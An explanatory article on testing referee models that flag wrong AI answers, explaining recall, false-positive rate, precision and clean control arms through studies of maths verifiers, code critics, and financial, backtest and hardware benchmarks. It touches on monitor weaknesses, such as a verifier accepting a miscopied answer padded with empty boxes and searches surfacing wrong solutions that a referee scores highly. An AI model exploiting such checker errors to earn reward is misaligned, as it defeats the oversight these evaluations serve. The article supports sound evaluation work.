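# Referee models that flag wrong AI answers: precision, false positives and the clean control arm

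## What does a referee model do, and what errors can it make?

A referee model is an AI model, or sometimes an ordinary program, that checks whether another AI model's answer is wrong. It flags the answers it classifies as wrong, and a person or another program then decides what to do with them. Researchers also call these systems verifiers, judges, critics, reviewers or auditors, depending on the setting. A referee can err by failing to flag a wrong answer or by flagging a correct one.

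Suppose a referee model receives a school problem and another model's worked answer. In the problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three of the six drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left? The answer says that Tina starts with 36 sodas, and that the first three people drink 9, the next two drink 8 and the last drinks 5. It then gives the total as 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25, which leaves 11. The arithmetic is correct, but the 3 in the total doesn't correspond to any sodas that people drank. The party drank 22 sodas, which leaves 14, so the referee should flag the answer.

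This mistake appears in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which gives the working as the reference solution to a sample problem, with 11 as the final answer. The problem comes from GSM8K, the paper's set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. The paper estimates that fewer than 2% of them contain errors that break the problem. A program that only compares answers with the stored one would pass 11 and flag 14, while a referee that does the sum would flag 11 and pass 14.

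Some referees evaluate a model's answers before the user sees them. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and returned only the one that their referee scored highest. In code review, a referee checks a program or a proposed change before anyone relies on it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a referee that OpenAI built on a GPT-4 model. The task was to write a Python function that opens files only inside a directory called /safedir, and ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT flagged this as insecure because a user could get past the check by giving another directory a similar name, such as /safedir2.

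OpenAI has since made code review by a model routine. In a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that a review model reads every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. That figure does not measure either kind of error very well, since developers cannot react to a bug that the referee missed. In a post of the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI uses model review because coding systems soon produce more code than people can check thoroughly.

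Referees also read documents and grade answers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems that look for errors in scientific papers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward for each answer that a checker accepts, so the checker's mistakes become part of what the model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes.

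### Referees with and without the answer key

A deployable referee has to work without the known correct answer, because in real use nobody has it. Many checkers in the research literature do have it. The usual checker in mathematics training, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored reference. The usual checker for code runs the program against tests written in advance.

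A referee model that has the answer key only has to compare answers, for example by checking whether 0.5 equals 1/2. Without the key, it has to solve the problem itself or find the faulty step. A program can be excellent at comparing numbers but unable to find a faulty step, so a good result with the key is no evidence of a good result without it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for both situations, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker that held the correct answers accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones. A language-model verifier that received only the problem and the model's solution accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones. In one case, the rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 because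 the stored answer was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. In another, the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The model miscopied the problem and then printed a long row of empty answer boxes, and the language-model verifier accepted this. These counts date from 2025 and don't show how often a current referee errs, but they do show that the rule-based checker's results on wrong answers gave no indication of how many the language-model verifier would accept.

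Developers can still use the answer key to build and test a deployable referee. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on solutions labelled right or wrong with the key, then had it judge new solutions without one. Testers also need the key to score the referee's verdicts. The referee is still deployable if the material it receives when it judges would also be available in use, as a manual or an encyclopedia article might be.

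Sometimes researchers accidentally use the answer key to produce a result. *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of panels of language models that judge factual claims, corrects one such error. An earlier version of the analysis reported that a panel given reference texts accepted none of the false claims in one control test. That result came from a simulation in which the researchers had replaced the panel's verdicts with the correct labels. When they ran the actual panel, it accepted 42 of 300 corrupted claims and all 300 clean ones. The reference texts did not cover the inserted falsehoods, so many of them passed a check for consistency with the texts.

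### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a tester gives a referee 200 answers, 100 wrong and 100 correct. The referee flags 90 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones. If we count a flag as a positive result, like a positive test for a disease, the verdicts fall into four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
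| Correct answers | 10 (false positives, or false alarms) | 90 (true negatives) | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the referee flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct answers that it flags, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The referee flagged 100 answers, of which 90 were wrong, so precision is 90%. Recall and precision are equal here only because the number of flags happens to equal the number of wrong answers.

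The base rate is the share of answers reaching the referee that are wrong. In the table it is 100 of 200, or 50%, because the tester chose that share. In use it depends on the model under review and what people ask it. Precision falls as wrong answers become rarer, even if recall and FPR stay the same.

The 100 correct answers form the test's clean control arm, a set of answers known to be correct that the referee judges under the same conditions as the wrong ones. Without them, a referee that flags everything would look perfect. The wrong answers can contain natural errors, which a model made by itself, or planted errors, which somebody inserted on purpose. A correct answer and a wrong one that differ only in the error form a matched pair. A correct soda calculation and a copy with a stray 3 added would be one such pair.

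A referee's operating point is its recall and FPR in one configuration, here 90% and 10%. It depends on two separate properties. Discrimination is how well the referee tells wrong answers from correct ones, and the criterion is how readily it flags answers. Many referees give each answer a score, such as the probability that it is correct, and flag answers that score below a threshold someone has chosen. Moving the threshold changes the criterion but not discrimination, so raising it catches more wrong answers but also flags more correct ones. Better discrimination would raise recall without flagging more correct answers.

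The four cells classify each answer as a whole, so they don't show when a referee that writes comments flags a wrong answer for the wrong reason. McAleese and colleagues faced this problem with critiques that described a serious bug correctly but added a false claim about another part of the code. They had raters score separately whether a critique caught the known bug and whether it contained any invented ones. Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on what counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final number, and they note that some solutions get there by flawed reasoning. Flagging such a solution is a false alarm only if correctness is judged by the final answer alone.

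### What papers mean by "false positive"

A good part of the literature reverses these terms. In reinforcement learning, a model earns its reward when the checker accepts its answer, so researchers there treat acceptance as the positive result. In Gupta and Joshi and in Cai and colleagues, a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts (a miss in the table above), and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects (a false alarm).

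One false-positive rate in the survey is easy to misread because it counts wrong answers that the model accepts, not correct answers that it flags. In a test whose wrong answers were synthetic corruptions, Gupta and Joshi reported a false-positive rate of 2.0% for AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers. The model also rejected 39.2% of correct answers. If a flag counts as a positive, the model's recall is 98.0%, the share of wrong answers it flags, and its FPR is 39.2%, the share of correct answers it flags. It therefore raises false alarms on about two in every five correct answers, far more than the reported 2.0% might suggest.

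| Term, with acceptance as positive | What it measures | Same quantity, with the flag as positive |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong answers accepted | 100% minus recall |
| False-negative rate | Share of correct answers rejected | False-positive rate |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of correct answers accepted | 100% minus false-positive rate |
| True-negative rate | Share of wrong answers rejected | Recall |
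| Precision | Share of accepted answers that are correct | None of the measures above; it describes the answers without a flag |

"Recall" is the easiest of these to misread, because a high value sounds good under either convention. The survey reports an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based checkers in mathematics. Recall here is the share of correct answers the checkers accept, so their FPR is 7% to 14%. It does not measure how many wrong answers they catch.

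Other papers do count the flag as positive. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models notice a false premise in a user's request for a recommendation. The models judged requests rather than answers, but the error rates are calculated the same way. Each model was tested on 400 matched pairs of clean and corrupted requests. Across all 11 models, 24 of the 4,400 responses to clean requests wrongly criticised the request, which the paper reports as a false-positive rate of 0.55%. The models caught the false premise in 49.45% of the corrupted cases.

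A third usage changes the denominator. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the false-positive rate is the share of all flags raised on clean papers that a panel of adjudicators judged clearly false. A flag on a clean paper can be right, since a paper without a planted error may still contain a natural one. This rate can rise even when the number of false flags falls. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 out of 131 flags to 9 out of 69, but the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

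Cai and colleagues report rates of 33.6% and 16.2% for their language-model verifier, using yet another denominator. They divide the 168 wrong answers it accepted and the 81 correct answers it rejected by all 500 items. Recall and FPR can't be calculated from these rates without also knowing how many of the 500 answers were wrong. It is therefore worth checking which verdict counts as positive and what the denominator is for any published rate.

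### Early history

Cobbe and colleagues trained an early referee model, using models of the GPT-3 family with 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their referee ranked solutions rather than flagging wrong ones. They found that picking the highest-ranked of many solutions improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. With the smaller model, performance rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the search finding wrong solutions that the referee scored highly.

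In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to find problems in code, largely using code written by ChatGPT in which paid contractors had planted subtle bugs. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also invented bugs and raised petty complaints far more often than they did. People working with CriticGPT made these errors less often than the model alone, but more often than people working without it. The researchers compared the trade-off to the one between precision and recall. OpenAI's announcement describes a search procedure that lets the user set how aggressively the critic looks for problems, but the researchers did not know which setting was best.

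They also ran the critic over answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who had read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. If only substantial problems count as errors, the 24% approximates the critic's precision on that data, although the contractors' judgement was not independent of the critique.

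## Why must a referee be tested on correct answers too?

A program that flags every answer without reading it has perfect recall. Given 100 wrong answers, it flags all 100, just as a referee that can really find errors would. A test made only of wrong answers gives both the same score.

A test with only wrong answers can't measure a referee's false-positive rate, which is the share of correct answers it flags. Precision and accuracy don't show whether it would flag correct answers either. Precision is 100% for any referee that flags anything, because every answer it could flag is wrong. Accuracy equals recall, because both are the share of answers flagged.

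Precision in use depends on recall, the base rate and the false positive rate (FPR), which can only be measured on correct answers. Suppose a referee with 90% recall checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 90 of the wrong answers. If its FPR is 1%, it also flags 9 correct answers, and 91% of its flags are right. If its FPR is 50%, it also flags 450 correct answers, and only 17% of its flags are right. A test on wrong answers alone would show 90% recall in both cases.

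Reading a referee's explanations is useful, but it doesn't replace the clean control arm, because a referee can explain real errors correctly and still flag errors in correct answers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch most bugs, often for the wrong reason, so the researchers checked the explanations behind 1,309 correct detections. The models had named the real defect in 94% of them, but they also routinely rejected correct designs.

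The answers in the clean arm have to be correct. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human reviewers rechecked 25 apparent false alarms and could not confirm that any of them were false alarms.

### Fourteen runs on the same financial statements

In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) used the annual reports of 43 large US companies to test whether language models can tell if a company's accounts are consistent. Panda changed one number in copies of the accounts so that, for example, net income on the income statement no longer matched net income on the cash flow statement. The main comparison used 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with a planted error. Every model received the same checklist of sums to verify.

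Nine of the 14 complete runs had 100% recall. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors and flagged none of the clean statements. Seven other runs flagged all 105 sets: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5.

| System | Recall | FPR | Recall minus FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% | 100% |
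| Program with fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% | 51.6 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 29.1 | 77.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 19.1 | 64.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 14.9 | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 4.7 | 60.2% | 75.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 3.4 | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 3.1 | 59.8% | 74.4% |
| The seven runs that flagged everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 59.0% | 74.3% |

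The 59.0% precision of the seven runs is just the share of faulty statements in the test, 62 of 105. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict on every faulty set and disagreed on 41 sets, all of them clean. If Panda had tested only faulty statements, the two models would have looked identical.

Even a simple program can reach perfect recall by flagging everything. With 15 accounting rules, Panda's program raised no false alarms but missed about half the errors. With 30 rules, it caught all the errors but also flagged every clean set, because some of the added rules fail on correct accounts.

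A few clean items aren't enough if the tester reports only overall accuracy. In the full collection of 1,985 sets, 97.8% contain an error, so a program that flags every set would be 97.8% accurate.

The prompt may have caused many of the false alarms, so the test does not establish that the seven models would flag everything under any prompt. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model had found a real numerical gap, but the gap came from items that the simplified statements left out. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and flagged the mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The prompt's checklist included checking whether those three items add up to that total. Panda wrote another version of the prompt that warns about missing items but did not compare the models on it.

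Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also overstates how well it detects errors, because some of the altered numbers had telltale decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement otherwise given in whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model's recall fell to 79.0%, while its FPR stayed at 0%. With only 43 clean sets, the 95% confidence interval for that FPR reaches 8.2%. The runs date from March and May 2026. The two newer Claude models in the comparison flagged everything, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about its successor.

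### Forty-eight matched pairs of backtests

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. The result can be misleading if the simulation uses information that a trader wouldn't have had at the time, such as the next day's price. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such flaws. They built 48 matched pairs of backtests, six for each of eight types of flaw, and presented every backtest both in prose and as code.

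The flawed and clean backtests in each pair share the same strategy, dates, code style, labels and reporting format, and differ in one detail of the method. The clean backtest also includes the precautions a careful researcher would take, such as realistic trading costs and a gap between training and test data. The clean arm is therefore a hard test, because a referee that reacts to suspicious-sounding words will flag those precautions. A simple rule-based program flagged all 48 clean backtests in code and caught only a quarter of the flawed ones.

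In one pair, the clean code delays each trading signal by one step, while the flawed code computes the signal from a future return. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged the flawed version and cited the right lines. It also flagged the clean version for data leakage, citing lines that are there to prevent it. Someone who saw only the second verdict might well have thought it was correct.

Ulesov and colleagues used three prompts. The open prompt gave no list of possible flaws, the closed prompt included the list, and the clean-aware prompt added that clean backtests are common. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced these results:

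| Prompt | Form | Flawed items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Prose | 39 of 48 (81.2%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| Open | Code | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 45 of 48 (93.8%) |
| Closed | Prose | 48 of 48 (100%) | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |
| Closed | Code | 48 of 48 (100%) | 10 of 48 (20.8%) |
| Clean-aware | Prose | 48 of 48 (100%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| Clean-aware | Code | 48 of 48 (100%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |

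With the open prompt on code, only 35 of the model's 80 flags (44%) were right. Half the items in the test were flawed, so flagging items at random would have been more accurate. The model's misses were concentrated in a few types of flaw. It caught all 18 cases of three well-known flaws: using future data, leaving out companies that failed, and searching the data until something looks profitable. It caught only one of six cases where a preprocessing step used the full dataset, and two of six where the strategy fitted one market period too closely.

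Adding the list of flaws to the prompt raised recall to 100%, and adding the remark about clean backtests then removed the remaining false alarms. On code, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 11.7% to 34.3% with the closed prompt and 0% to 7.4% with the clean-aware prompt. Missed flaws and false alarms both fell from the open prompt to the clean-aware prompt, so the prompts did more than change how readily the model flagged answers.

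Ulesov and colleagues then gave three more models the code and the clean-aware prompt. The last column below shows the share of flawed items for which the model named the right flaw, cited the right lines and proposed a relevant fix.

| Model | Recall | FPR (95% interval) | Flaw, lines and fix all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 0% (0–7.4%) | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.5% | 0% (0–7.4%) | 85.4% |
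| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 16.7% (8.7–29.6%) | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 79.2% (65.7–88.3%) | 75.0% |

Three models have 100% recall, but their false positive rates range from 0% to 79.2%. GPT-4.1 mini explained the real flaws best of the four models but also flagged eight clean backtests, which is another reason not to rely on explanations alone.

The role assigned in the prompt also affected false positives. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on code with the clean-aware prompt, changing only the role. Out of 48 clean items per role, the model flagged none as an "auditor", one as a "quant reviewer", five as a "skeptical reviewer" and six as a "risk manager". Recall was 100% in the first three roles and 95.8% for the risk manager, so the more suspicious roles didn't catch any more wrong answers. With so few clean items, the size of the effect is uncertain.

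The models also reported their confidence, but high confidence was a poor guide to whether a verdict was right. Confidence was in the top band, above 0.85, in 281 audits, and 35.0% of the verdicts on clean items in that band were false alarms. The two roles that raised the most false alarms had somewhat lower average confidence, at 0.928 and 0.911, than the auditor, at 0.953. Based on these averages, a confidence filter would probably discard the worse roles' flags first, since it removes low-confidence flags. Ulesov and colleagues conclude that it would discard the better roles' flags first. The 35.0% false alarm rate is a better reason to distrust such a filter.

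All the backtests are synthetic, each model judged each item once per condition, and the researchers did not complete their planned comparison with human reviewers. Three of the four models date from 2024 or 2025, and all four are small, cheap versions. We therefore can't infer much about the strongest current models from the false positive rates, but the tie in recall shows how much we can miss by testing without clean items.

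### When a detection rate near 50% is informative

A clean arm can also make a modest result more credible. The models in *RPCBench* caught only about 49% of the false premises in users' requests, a rate they could have reached by indiscriminately objecting to half of all requests. The clean arm rules that out, because they objected to only 0.55% of the matched clean requests.

The pairs are similar enough to make this comparison fair. In the original version of one pair, the user wants breakfast at a restaurant called First Watch at 10 a.m. on a Sunday and asks whether it will be open. In the corrupted version, the user says the restaurant is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives. In both versions, the model has the opening hours, which include Sunday from 7:00 to 14:30.

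The low FPR does not apply to a referee told to find errors, because the models here were asked to recommend something and had little reason to object. Their detection rate also varied with the type of fault. In the full set of 4,623 corrupted requests, they detected 76.8% of premises that the available data could not support, such as a maximum reading time when the data gave no reading times, but only 10.0% of requests that left out necessary information. Three language models judged whether each response contained an objection, and human annotators agreed with their combined verdict in 95.2% of 500 cases.

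In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven models with visible reasoning, the reasoning identified the false premise but the answer didn't mention it. Counting these as detections would require a separate clean arm to measure how often the reasoning also flags valid requests.

### Scores that combine both arms

Testers often want one number for ranking referees. Recall minus FPR is the simplest one that uses both arms. Statisticians call it Youden's J, from a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect referee and 0 for one that flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random. It is negative if the referee flags correct answers more often than wrong ones, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did with the open prompt on code (−0.21).

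Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing a referee that will compare the error rates of other models. If a share x of a model's answers is wrong, a referee with recall R and false-positive rate F flags this share of them:

y = R·x + F·(1 − x)

If two models' true error rates differ by Δx, the shares of their answers that the referee flags differ by (R − F)·Δx, or J times the true difference. A referee with a J of 0.61 would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 6.1. This holds only if the referee has the same recall and FPR on both models' answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and (100% − FPR), ranks referees in the same order as J. It is 100% for a perfect referee and 50% for a random one.

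J doesn't show how many false alarms come with the extra catches. Collot and colleagues compare two referees on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. Referee A catches 63 violations and flags 133 acceptable responses. Referee B catches 47 and flags 69. A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, but only 32% of its flags are right, against 41% for B. It finds 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms. A scores higher because J is the share of violations caught minus the share of acceptable responses flagged. With 83 violations and 917 acceptable responses, one miss lowers J as much as about 11 false alarms. A team that has to read every flag may well prefer B.

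Pair accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the referee flags the wrong member and passes the correct one. A referee that flags everything scores 0%, and one that tosses a coin for each member scores 25%. In *RPCBench* the models got both members right in 2,158 of 4,400 pairs, or 49.05%. According to the published counts, they flagged neither request in 2,218 of the remaining pairs, both in 18, and only the clean one in 6. Pair accuracy alone doesn't show this breakdown, because a referee that flagged both members of every failed pair would have the same score. J is pair accuracy minus the share of pairs in which the referee flags only the correct member, so J and pair accuracy are almost equal here.

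Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, used a harmonic mean, which is low if either of its parts is low. Their test contains 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the model has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on the faulty solutions with accuracy on the correct ones:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and b is 100% minus the FPR. Flagging a faulty solution at the wrong step counts as a failure, so a is lower than recall when the model makes such mistakes. In 2024, o1-mini averaged 87.9 and GPT-4o 61.9 across the four parts of the test.

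The harmonic mean favors referees that are about equally accurate on wrong and correct answers, and it doesn't show whether a referee more often misses wrong answers or flags correct ones. If the location of errors were ignored, a referee with 95% recall and a 50% FPR would score 65.5, as would one with 50% recall and a 5% FPR. A third referee, with 70% recall and a 30% FPR, would score 70 and rank first. It would rank last by J (recall minus FPR), at 0.40 against 0.45 for the other two.

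Zheng and colleagues call their score F1, but the usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ignores correct answers that the referee passes. In Panda's test, the seven runs that flagged every answer would score zero by the ProcessBench formula, but their usual F1 is 74.3%, higher than the 68.1% of the fixed-rule program that raised no false alarms.

A score can also include a stricter rule about explanations. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer relies on a superseded clause. Like J, its score is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate on matched correct answers, but a catch counts only if the model gives the right reason. Any finding on a correct answer counts as a false alarm, so a referee that flags everything with made-up reasons scores below zero.

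Ulesov and colleagues score a referee as its recall minus a weight times its FPR, so the tester can choose how much false alarms matter. With a weight of 0.25, GPT-4.1 mini beats Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.96 to 0.88. With a weight of 1, which gives J, Gemini leads 0.88 to 0.83, and with a weight of 2 it leads 0.88 to 0.67.

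## How should the clean control arm be built, and how large must it be?

All of these scores depend on the referee's FPR, which depends on the correct answers that the tester gives the referee. The tester has to decide whether to match each correct answer to a wrong one, whether to use planted or natural errors, who confirms that the clean items are clean, whether a flag has to name the real error to count, and how many items to include.

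*RTLReviewBench* is a good example because its paper documents each of these choices. The benchmark tests whether a model can review a circuit design written in Verilog, a hardware description language, without simulating it. Each of its 114 designs has a written specification, a module (a block of Verilog code) that meets the specification, and a module that doesn't. The referee receives the specification and only one of the two modules, then answers "correct" or "buggy", or abstains. Twelve reviewers took the test in 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4.

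### Matched or unmatched items

If the clean items in a test are shorter or simpler than the wrong ones, a referee can score well just by flagging long or complicated answers. Matching the clean items to the wrong ones prevents this. The two modules in each hardware pair have the same specification and the same inputs and outputs, so the task doesn't reveal which module the referee has received. The pairs aren't matched exactly, since most of the faulty modules are failed attempts by a language model and the correct ones are reference solutions from existing benchmarks. The two may therefore differ in style, and some referees may have seen the reference solutions in training.

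*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses several kinds of clean item, each designed to expose a different shortcut. The referee has to check whether an answer cites an RFC, one of the internet's numbered technical standards, that was in force on a given date. RFC 7145, for example, replaced RFC 5046. The researchers took 48 such replacements from the publisher's index, wrote three answers about each, and then added a decoy about a different pair of documents.

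| Item | What the answer cites | Correct? | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 5046, for a date after its replacement | No | |
| Control | RFC 7145, for the same date | Yes | Flagging every answer |
| Date control | RFC 5046, for a date before its replacement | Yes | Flagging old documents without checking the date |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | Yes | Flagging any document that has a newer relative |

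In the basic version of the test, the referee sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentions the replacement, so the referee has to infer it.

The choice of clean items can greatly change the result. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also flagged 23 of the 48 controls as out of date or not yet published, so its recall minus false positive rate was 40 points. It flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, so using those as the clean arm lowers the score to −2 points. The model was flagging old documents whatever the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced its false alarms on date controls to 5 of 48.

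In the main test, all four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B) flagged six to nine decoys as out of date, but at most three controls and at most three date controls. Every decoy they flagged had almost the same title as the newer document. GPT-5.5's FPR was 16.7% on decoys and 6.3% on all 144 clean items. The combined figure depends on the mix of clean items, so it is better to report each kind separately.

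Even careful matching can leave a clue to which items are decoys. The researchers matched the decoys on dates and title similarity, and on topic where they could, but found after the runs that the abstracts differed. An RFC that replaces one with the same title usually repeats much of the old abstract (median similarity 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), while an RFC that only updates another usually doesn't (0.17). A referee could therefore separate many faults from decoys by comparing the wording of the abstracts, without working out whether one document had replaced the other.

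The clean items should also come with the kind of reference material the referee will have in use. When the researchers added a line from a correct record of replacements, three of the four models stopped flagging decoys, and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged four instead of nine. The researchers then removed 24 replacements from the record, so it listed those old documents as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of the 24 faults from the texts alone but caught only one with the incomplete record, and GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. A test that used only a correct record would have missed these losses.

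One advantage of unmatched items is that they can be a random sample of the correct answers a referee would be given in use. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested referees on short Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The clean arm was a random sample of 150 from the 910 programs that had passed hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times and flagged 16.0% of the clean ones at least once.

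Decoys are designed to be hard to tell from faults, so the FPR on them may be higher than the FPR in use. A random sample is better for predicting precision, while matched items are better for finding out what a referee reacts to.

### Planted or natural errors

The easiest way to make a matched pair is to take a correct answer and plant an error in it. The tester then knows exactly what the error is. But planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones, as the telltale decimals in the test on company accounts showed.

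*RTLReviewBench* measures this difference directly. Of its 114 faulty modules, 97 contain natural errors that Qwen2.5-Coder models made while writing the design, and the other 17 contain faults that engineers wrote by hand. For 42 of the designs with natural errors, there is also a version with an automatically planted error, which is a single change to the correct module, such as a swapped operator or a reversed comparison. The natural and planted versions of a design share the same specification and correct module, so only the error differs.

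The 12 reviewers together gave 504 verdicts on each kind of error. They missed 28 of the natural errors (5.6%) and 9 of the planted ones (1.8%). Ten of the 12 missed more natural errors than planted ones. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for nine of the natural misses and four of the planted ones, but the other 11 reviewers still missed 19 natural errors and 5 planted ones in 462 verdicts on each kind. The paper suggests that a planted change is a single visible oddity, while a model's own error sits in code the model generated to look right.

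Measured recall also depends on the types of planted error, so a tester can raise or lower it by changing the mix. In the full set of 50 designs with planted errors, reviewers missed 5.0% of the modules in which the two branches of a conditional were swapped, but none of the 132 in which one logical operator replaced another.

The FPR was 22% with natural errors and 21% with planted ones. We should expect similar rates because both comparisons used the same correct modules. A test with planted errors can still measure the FPR properly, even if it overstates recall.

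Natural errors are harder to label because someone has to establish that the answer is wrong. In the hardware benchmark, six of these judgments were wrong.

### Who certifies an item as clean?

*RTLReviewBench* used simulation to label modules as correct or faulty. For each pair, a testbench (a program that feeds inputs to a module and checks its outputs) had to pass the correct module and fail the faulty one. Before this step, the author removed designs whose specification was incomplete or contradicted the reference solution, and designs whose comments gave away the answer. Of 363 candidate pairs, 120 remained after the author kept only one per design.

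After running the reviewers, the author inspected the modules that had narrowly failed the testbench. Six were not faulty. Three had logic identical to the reference solution but contained an instruction that delayed the output in simulation. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. All 12 reviewers had called one of the six correct, and the benchmark had counted their verdicts as 12 misses.

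These six modules accounted for 59 of the 118 misses on the 120 designs, and removing them cut the pooled miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. The three modules with a delay were also the only reason most reviewers appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the errors from one fine-tuned model. The paper reports results with and without the six modules.

That audit mainly affected recall, but the clean arm also had a labelling problem. All 12 reviewers rejected one module that the benchmark labels correct, and they had reason to, because its specification did not match the reference solution. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two modules labelled correct in the whole test, so this one accounts for half of its measured FPR. A better referee's FPR therefore depends more on a few doubtful labels.

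A label can also be accurate but record something different from what the referee was asked to judge. *Eval-Pair Matrix* changed one fact in the source passages for each of 275 questions, for example changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages, and the same three models then judged every answer against the originals. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted falsehood, but the judges had to flag any factual error.

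According to the labels, the judges raised 209 false alarms in 1,087 verdicts, a false positive rate of 19%. A human reviewer examined 25 of these flags and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, two answers had the wrong label, and one case was unclear. One of the answers avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but linked an accounting rule to recent changes at the commission. The judge was right to flag it because the source attributed the rule to another body.

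We can't conclude that all 209 flags were right, because only one reviewer checked them, that reviewer took a strict view of what the sources supported, and the cases came from selected categories instead of a random sample. The same reviewer also checked 31 answers that the judges had passed and that were labeled clean, and found no errors. Without a check of passed answers, errors that the referee missed stay in the clean arm and count as correct passes.

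Dong found similar problems in items built for the test. Each of 74 clean items contained a scientific program, a log of its run, a results file and a short report. GPT-5.6 Terra read each item four times and flagged 12 of them. Eight of the flags identified real defects in Dong's items. Some items misstated where the inputs came from, and others had a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. The other four flags rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that didn't exist. The apparent FPR was 16.2%, but it falls to 6.1% (4 of 66) without the eight defective items.

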